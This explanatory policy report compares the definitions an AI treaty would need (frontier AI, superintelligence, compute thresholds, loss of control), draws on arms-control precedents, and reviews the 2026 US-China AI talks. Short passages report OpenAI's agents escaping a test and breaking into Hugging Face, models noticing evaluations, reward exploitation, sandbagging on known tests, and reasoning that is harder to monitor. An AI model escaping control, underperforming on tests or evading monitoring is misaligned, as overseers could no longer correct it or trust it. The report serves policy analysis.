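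The fullest definitions written for a treaty come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. One version, *Article II*, is on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A November 2025 paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, keeps most of that wording and adds limits on computing power to the definitions. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats those limits.

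### Frontier AI

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. If "today" means November 2023, the category now includes many cheap models. If it means the current date, an unchanged model can leave the category when a competitor releases a better one.

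*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper, defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety. A leading model without such capabilities therefore falls outside the category, even if an older model that has them remains in it.

California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers can apply this test easily, but it leaves out some models that most people would call frontier AI. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*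 (2026).

A reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that McCandlish's statement covers most of the models, not all, so the largest may have used more compute. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models near 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Developers usually keep these figures secret, so outsiders cannot check either account.

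### Superintelligence

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The MIRI paper starts from much the same idea, but its draft treaty defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. The term covers any AI so far above human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

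These definitions cover different systems. A system that surpassed every expert in virology, hacking and strategy but wrote novels poorly would not fit the statement's description, but the draft treaty might cover it. Nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, and the answer depends partly on its access to networks and laboratories and on how well people can defend themselves.

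The draft avoids this problem by requiring the parties to presume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. In practice, what was illegal would depend on the numerical limits.

An American executive order has made the word "superintelligence" harder to use in a treaty. The order, issued on 29 September 2026, told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind. It did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). One federal definition, from a 2020 law, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That includes spam filters, so an American official could correctly call a spam filter Super Intelligence. If a treaty banned superintelligence without defining it, lawyers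 could argue over whether the ban used the word in its usual sense or in the order's.

OpenAI's leaders use "superintelligence" in yet another way. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their proposal treats superintelligence as a range of abilities, so it needs a scale to measure them, whereas MIRI's draft prohibits superintelligence altogether and only has to define where it begins.

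### Compute thresholds

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the number of operations in advance, so their draft sets three limits on training compute:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, the draft bans post-training, which is any training of a model after its initial training. All further training of models that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.
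- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans any training run.

The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. This limit is twice the one that the book calls clearly safe, according to a note to the book's Article II. The paper describes its numbers as best guesses, and a technical body could propose changes to them.

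Existing laws set much higher thresholds and impose much lighter duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's threshold is ten times higher, and its law mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report certain incidents.

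The two thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, a provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In California, a model below 10²⁶ FLOP is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI, and GPT-4 was the first. Anthropic supported California's higher threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. Sacks objected that this would impose costs on smaller companies and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. California's law already addresses part of this objection by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company thinks it trains more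 efficiently, though this is a guess because it cannot see their figures.

Any fixed compute limit also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. They put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their limit. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit about fifteen months later. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

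American export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s. LawAI notes that the government had to revise its threshold for a "high-performance computer" six times within a decade. backslashN worried, after reading Anthropic's figures, that computers too small to monitor might soon be enough for dangerous training, or might be already.

### What counts as one training run?

To apply a compute threshold, the parties must agree which operations to count. MIRI's draft defines a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. This includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good results. The draft's rule for counting operations also stops a developer from reducing the total by using less precise arithmetic.

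California counts the compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The EU also counts cumulatively, and it includes compute used to generate synthetic data before release. Suppose a developer has a large model write millions of practice problems, then trains a small model on them. The EU would count the operations that produced the problems. It is doubtful that MIRI's definition would include them, because writing the problems does not change any model's parameters.

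### A model with 20 billion parameters

Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, about two for making a prediction and four for working out how to improve the parameters:

6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

| Threshold | FLOP | What it triggers | Does the run cross it? |
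|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, monitoring | 10²² | Approval by inspectors | Yes |
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | 10²³ | An indication that the model is general-purpose | Yes |
| MIRI, post-training | 10²³ | A ban | No, because this is the initial training |
| MIRI, all training | 10²⁴ | A ban | No |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption of systemic risk | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Frontier model status | No |

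MIRI's limit on chips would reinforce its limit on training. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two years and five months to complete this run. A thousand would take two weeks, but the limit on chips would require them to be in a monitored facility.

To make the model better at mathematics and programming, the developer then trains it on 75 billion more tokens of worked solutions, which takes another 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s in the developer's own building could finish this in about 13 days. The total rises to only 6.09 × 10²³ FLOP, so the model doesn't reach another threshold in Europe or California. Under MIRI's draft, the new run falls just short of the monitoring threshold, so the developer doesn't have to report it.

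The developer could then repeat this. Twelve such runs would use 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than the draft allows for a single post-training run. But Articles II and IV apply the limits to each run and do not specify when several runs on one model count as one. The drafters could close this gap by adding up all the training a model receives, as California does. Inspectors would then need a reliable history of every model, including modified copies.

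Later training can make a large difference. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, yet their scores on a broad index of ability rose from 130 to 140.5, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic may have used far more compute for this later training than the invented developer did, so the example shows a gap in the rules but not how much a small run would achieve. A developer can also improve a model without training it, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer.

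### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring models by how well they predict text. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely options. If the probability is always one half, its perplexity is 2. In general, researchers average −ln(*p*) over a long text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. This average is the loss, *L*, and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, so both fall as predictions improve.

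Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so the quality of its predictions is the best guide to progress. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity (a measure of prediction quality) "and other measurements", and not pass them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

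Perplexity has advantages over training compute. It reflects better methods as well as bigger computers, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, but he has three objections to basing a limit on it. 机器之心 sets out these objections with Anthropic's figures.

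Loss does not measure the ability that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game a limit on loss. They could make their models look worse at prediction by changing the last stage of training or adding other training objectives. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. By contrast, making a model look worse on tests of ability would mean selling a worse product or lying.

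Finally, a limit on initial training would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, an approach Kaplan considers riskier. If a reward contains a mistake, heavy training can teach a model to exploit that mistake. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the smallest had the worst score for misaligned behaviour, 3.19, and the largest had the best, 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. He concedes that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

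The objection about reinforcement learning is the most convincing of the three because it rests on a comparison of many models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that, at the same perplexity, models anyone can download gained ability about half as fast as the best of them did overall. If this also held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to the share of the work of building new models that AI does itself.

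Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they split text into tokens differently and test on different data, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.313 for its first Claude model, from 2023, while OpenAI reports 0.732 for an unreleased model of November 2026, measured on OpenAI's own code. Nobody thinks the 2023 model is better, even though its reported loss is lower. An agreement would have to specify a common test text, keep it out of everyone's training data and measure loss per character instead of per token.

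Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding other measures, including tests of a model's abilities after all training is complete and tests of whether it can evade monitoring. Governments that adopted such tests would have to decide which abilities count as dangerous.

### Dangerous capabilities

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

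The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the framework, OpenAI also tracks whether a model can speed up AI research. MIRI's draft defines dangerous activities instead of capabilities, and it includes any activity that substantially increases the risk of superintelligence.

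Two invented models show how far these tests diverge:

- One model can guide a beginner through making a known poison and releasing it in a train station, where it might kill 200 people. It could meet California's test, but OpenAI's bar is higher. MIRI's definition would cover the work of building it only if that work also brought superintelligence closer.
- Another model refuses all help with weapons but can do the work of a leading AI researcher. OpenAI's framework and MIRI's draft would both treat this as a serious concern. California's definition does not list AI research among the ways a model can cause a catastrophe.

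### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which a panel of experts wrote for some 30 governments, reserves the term "loss of control" for extreme cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes it more broadly as the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but does not define the term.

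Whether an incident counts as a loss of control depends on which of these definitions is used. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was not a loss of control as the international report defines it, because people could still regain control. It arguably was one under the European wording, since OpenAI had failed to direct its agents reliably. Under California's rule on loss of control, it would count only if it had injured or killed someone.

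The definition of a frontier model also affects which incidents must be reported. California's reporting rule, for example, applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of this threshold. A treaty with a similar threshold could define loss of control well and still miss an incident because the model involved was trained with too little compute.

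## How much of the weapons record applies to frontier AI?

Governments can start talking about AI before they agree on all these terms. People disagree about how many can wait, and those on several sides cite arms control.

### Define now, define later or sign nothing

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It calls for "clear and verifiable red lines" but does not specify any. The organisers list some possible red lines separately and write that the definitions "will have to be the result of scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

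This openness let people who would have disagreed about the wording sign anyway. Governments similarly left their wording open when they promised in 2007 to ban harmful cluster munitions. But those governments had the power to keep their promise, and they knew roughly what a cluster munition was.

Critics object that a red line without a trigger commits nobody to anything, and that signatories may believe they have endorsed quite different rules. For example, one of the organisers' candidate red lines would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had not released them in the usual sense, and governments could argue about whether a platform for sharing AI models is critical infrastructure. Another candidate, a ban on letting AI systems decide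 to launch nuclear weapons, is much clearer. The objection is therefore fair to the call as a whole, but not to every red line it suggests. In December 2026, weeks before the call's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it sought.

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the American free-market think tank R Street before a summit in May 2026, advises the United States to "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". R Street argues that a treaty constrains the countries that obey it and rewards those that cheat or leave. Its examples are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Japan abandoned in the 1930s, and the biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

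Unclear terms caused neither failure. The naval treaty limited ships by displacement, which could be measured, and Japan left anyway. The Soviet programme was plainly illegal. The examples support R Street's worry about verification, but its claim that "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain" is too strong. Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, but tonnage was also only a rough guide to how well a ship could fight.

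MIRI has already drafted detailed definitions, but it doesn't expect governments to adopt its treaty straight away. It suggests the United States and China start with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The chemical weapons negotiators also had definitions early, but did not make agreement on them a condition for talks.

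### Four drafting techniques and one training run

The developer with the 20-billion-parameter model is a useful test case. It used 6 × 10²³ FLOP for initial training, then improved the model's mathematics and programming in twelve small rounds. Suppose it now sells the model as a programming assistant. The clauses in this table are invented, but each follows a technique that weapons negotiators used.

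| Technique | Model for it | Possible clause for AI | Result for the programming assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose criterion with schedules | Chemical Weapons Convention | Developers may train models only for permitted purposes, and schedules list the kinds of model that need inspection | Legal, though it may need inspection |
| Broad ban with an exclusion clause | Cluster munitions treaty | Developers may not train a general-purpose model unless it meets every condition on a list | Depends on the conditions |
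| Technical threshold | SALT II's rule on new missiles | No later version may score over five percent higher than the original on an agreed test | Illegal if the extra training worked well |
| Agreed statement | The 1972 missile agreements | For MIRI's limits, all later training of one model counts as a single run | Illegal, because the twelve rounds together exceed the limit on post-training |

The **purpose criterion** is much less useful for frontier AI. An engineer can calculate how much chlorine a waterworks needs, so an inspector can question a surplus. Training a programming assistant has no such limit, because more training usually makes it better at its job. The criterion would still cover a ministry that trained a model to attack power stations. But people who fear superintelligence mostly worry about developers who want to build something useful and lose control of it, and a rule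 about intent would not cover those developers.

The schedules would transfer better. Negotiators could list abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software. They could not list models as precisely as they list sarin, because even a little further training produces a different model. The programming assistant might well be able to find such flaws, so it would be open to inspection but still legal, as phosgene is when a plastics factory uses it.

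For the **broad ban**, suppose the exclusion clause has four cumulative criteria:

- Total training must stay below 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The developer must not train the model specially for hacking or virology.
- The developer must be able to withdraw every copy.
- Independent testers must find no severe danger before release.

The programming assistant meets the first two. It fails the third if the developer lets people download it, since nobody can recall those copies. The fourth is the hardest to apply. An inspector can count the bomblets in a shell, but no set of tests can show that a model has no dangerous use. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes testers who spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer then opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded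 within five days.

Such a clause at least puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the cluster munitions treaty put it on governments that wanted to keep a weapon. MIRI's draft also excludes narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, from its limits on research.

A **threshold** based on test scores would catch improvements that a limit on compute misses, provided the drafters chose the right baseline. Suppose the threshold is a 5 percent increase and each round of training raises the model's score by 4 percent. If inspectors compare each version only with the one before it, no round breaks the limit, even though the score rises by 60 percent over twelve rounds (1.04¹² ≈ 1.60). SALT II instead compared later versions of a new missile with fixed measurements. Under that rule, the developer would break the limit in the second round, with a total increase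 of about 8 percent.

But a missile's length stays the same when an inspector measures it, whereas a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. The developer could also submit a weaker version than the one it sells. Inspectors would need to confirm that they had tested the model customers used, with the same tools attached.

An **agreed statement** is the simplest way to settle whether the twelve rounds count together. It would not cover a new model that the developer trains from scratch on the assistant's answers, because that model has had no later training. Drafters could add another statement for that case, but they would first have to anticipate it, and both governments would have to accept the wording.

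### Which differences from weapons matter?

The models that a treaty would most need to cover don't exist yet, and anyone who has a model's files can copy them. Landmine negotiators had actual devices to sort, but biological weapons negotiators also had to plan for things that didn't exist yet. They used a criterion based on purpose, which covered future biological agents, but nobody found an acceptable way to count stocks of bacteria.

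Inspectors could count AI chips and track them somewhat as they track plutonium. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. However, existing models would raise the same dispute as existing plutonium. If a treaty banned only new training, each country would keep its best models, so the leading country would stay ahead. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and China might object to making even that gap permanent.

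The speed of AI development has no close parallel in the weapons talks. The first change to the chemical weapons treaty's schedules took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would fall to about a twelfth in 27 months (3^2.25 ≈ 12), and a compute limit that was right at the start would be about twelve times too high. The delay was tolerable under the chemical treaty because its purpose criterion already covered the unlisted poison. A treaty that relied on compute alone would have no second rule to apply while its limit was out of date.

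Most frontier developers are private companies, but the chemical weapons treaty also depends on companies. Governments must pass laws that bind chemical companies and let international inspectors into their plants. Those companies had little to lose from a ban on nerve agents, though, while an AI company's most advanced model may be its main product. AI companies would also worry about losing their secrets to inspectors, as American officials did during the talks on biological inspections. To address this concern, MIRI's draft would have inspectors examine sensitive data in person at the developer's secure site.

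The central difficulty with chemicals was that they have widespread civilian uses, and negotiators largely solved it. Chlorine can disinfect water or poison a town, but the two uses require different equipment. AI offers fewer outward signs of its intended use. A company that wants to repair its software and a criminal who wants to break into it can use the same model and ask it nearly the same question. The closest parallel among weapons is a laboratory that grows a germ to test defences against it, and the biological weapons treaty has never had a reliable way to check such laboratories.

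Some of the feared harms from AI haven't happened yet, but governments have banned weapons early in the past. In 1995, CCW members agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had deployed them widely. Those governments expected to give up little, whereas many governments expect AI to make them richer and stronger. They also disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Better drafting won't remove that disagreement, because it is about what a treaty should achieve.

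Developers could adjust their training to evade a measure, much as Russia offered an export missile with a range and payload just below the strictest export limits. A limit is stronger when evading it requires a larger sacrifice. A missile designer who stays under a range limit has to accept a shorter range, at least on paper. A developer who stays under a compute limit also gives something up, at least until methods improve. A limit on loss would be much weaker, because developers could evade it while giving up almost nothing.

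### Who could change the limits after signature?

Because AI changes quickly, any numerical limit would need frequent revision. MIRI's draft gives this task to a technical body that would test new models and update most definitions. Fundamental changes would need an amendment, and the parties would hold a review conference every three years. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a key threshold for up to thirty days without approval.

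Suppose researchers find a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual compute while the invented developer is halfway through its initial training. The director-general lowers the limit on training from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, so the run becomes illegal and the developer must stop. To keep the lower limit after thirty days, the director-general needs approval from an Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree. If either refuses, the developer can resume.

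The two governments would therefore hold most of the power. They would appoint the director-general, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. This makes the arrangement easier for them to accept, but it also lets one government block a necessary change for commercial reasons. Countries that joined later would have less say. They might also have to accept new limits without seeing the evidence, because the body would keep detailed test results secret unless the director-general decided that releasing them would reduce the risk of human extinction.

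Finke addresses the opposite problem of deciding when it is safe to relax a limit. Finke surveys earlier treaties, including the ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological weapons treaty. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke compares possible conditions by four criteria: whether they track the real risk, whether parties can verify them, whether they leave governments enough freedom, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent. No condition does well on all four. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the date may arrive while AI is still dangerous, and companies could spend the final year before it preparing to race ahead. Progress in safety research would track the risk much better, but experts disagree about how much progress is enough.

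Another possible condition for lifting the limits is an absence of AI incidents. Finke thinks someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and that a period without incidents under a treaty would be weak evidence of what would happen without the treaty. A government could also make AI look safer or more dangerous by choosing which kind of incident to count. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a Stanford count of 362 AI safety incidents in 2025 and a British group's count of 1,664 cases of AI out of control by August 2026.

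Finke recommends imposing a compute limit for five years and using that time to set up an organisation that proposes conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The precedent is a 1985 treaty on protecting the ozone layer, in which governments promised research because they were not yet sure which measures to take. Unlike the treaty, Finke's proposal would impose restrictions from the start, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did.

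Under Finke's rules, if the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may agree to extend the limit for two more years or let it end. A government that wants to resume development can therefore end the limit by refusing every proposed condition and every extension, whereas under MIRI's draft, refusing consent to a proposed change keeps the existing limits in place. A government that fears superintelligence would find Finke's default too weak, but MIRI's would be too restrictive for one that fears its rival will refuse to consent to changes.

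The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This would give the other members time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the technical body could act to ensure that the departing country did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and the country would have to cooperate. Few governments would easily accept this from a body that a rival helps to control.

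### What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and each meeting produced some language on AI.

| Meeting | What officials announced | What remained undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | "Standard guardrails" | What the guardrails would cover |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Which incidents to report, and who decides |
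| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Which decisions are "major", and what counts as involvement |

The May talks on AI produced no working group or signed text, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. The two governments endorsed "strategic stability" at the same summit, but CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, notes that they define that phrase differently too.

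In September, US and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before the summit that month, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), although both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

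The two governments used different names for the subject of their talks. The White House announcement referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese announcement used "AI" in both places (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026).

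The difference is harmless for now because both sides mean AI in general. If they later negotiated a ban on superintelligence in the narrower sense, they would need an agreed statement to separate the two meanings.

A more immediate problem for the incident channel is that its alert threshold is unsettled. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Huxiu reports that they had not agreed on who would judge whether a threat was serious, or whether one side could set the threshold alone. China insisted on equal treatment. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that by mid-November public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

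A case from spring 2026 shows why these details matter. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship, and its output wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report on it and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

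It is unclear whether the United States would have had to report this through the channel. The chatbot's mistake harmed nobody, and no system had escaped control, but the mistake could have started a military confrontation. Reporting it would also have meant telling China about an intelligence failure. But without a reporting threshold, officials would have far too much to report. The British group recorded 306 cases of AI out of control in July, or about ten a day.

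At the November meeting in Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed on a principle for military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, gave two versions of it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, but the second might not. The cargo ship case would satisfy both versions, even if the boarding had gone ahead, because people read the chatbot's report and ordered the operation.

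BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a short report by a news aggregator, adds that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without discussing a specific definition. The two leaders do not seem to share an aim that a definition could serve. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. A government with that goal is unlikely to let an international body lower the limit on its companies' training runs, even for thirty days.

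The talks so far are close to what R Street recommended, with channels for a crisis and no enforceable limits. They also overlap with the early steps of MIRI's path to a treaty, although R Street wants to stop short of one. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments may first need shared definitions for testing. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). To compare results, officials would have to agree on what a test measures and what counts as a dangerous score. They could adopt those definitions as a working characterization without accepting any limit, and revise it when the models changed.
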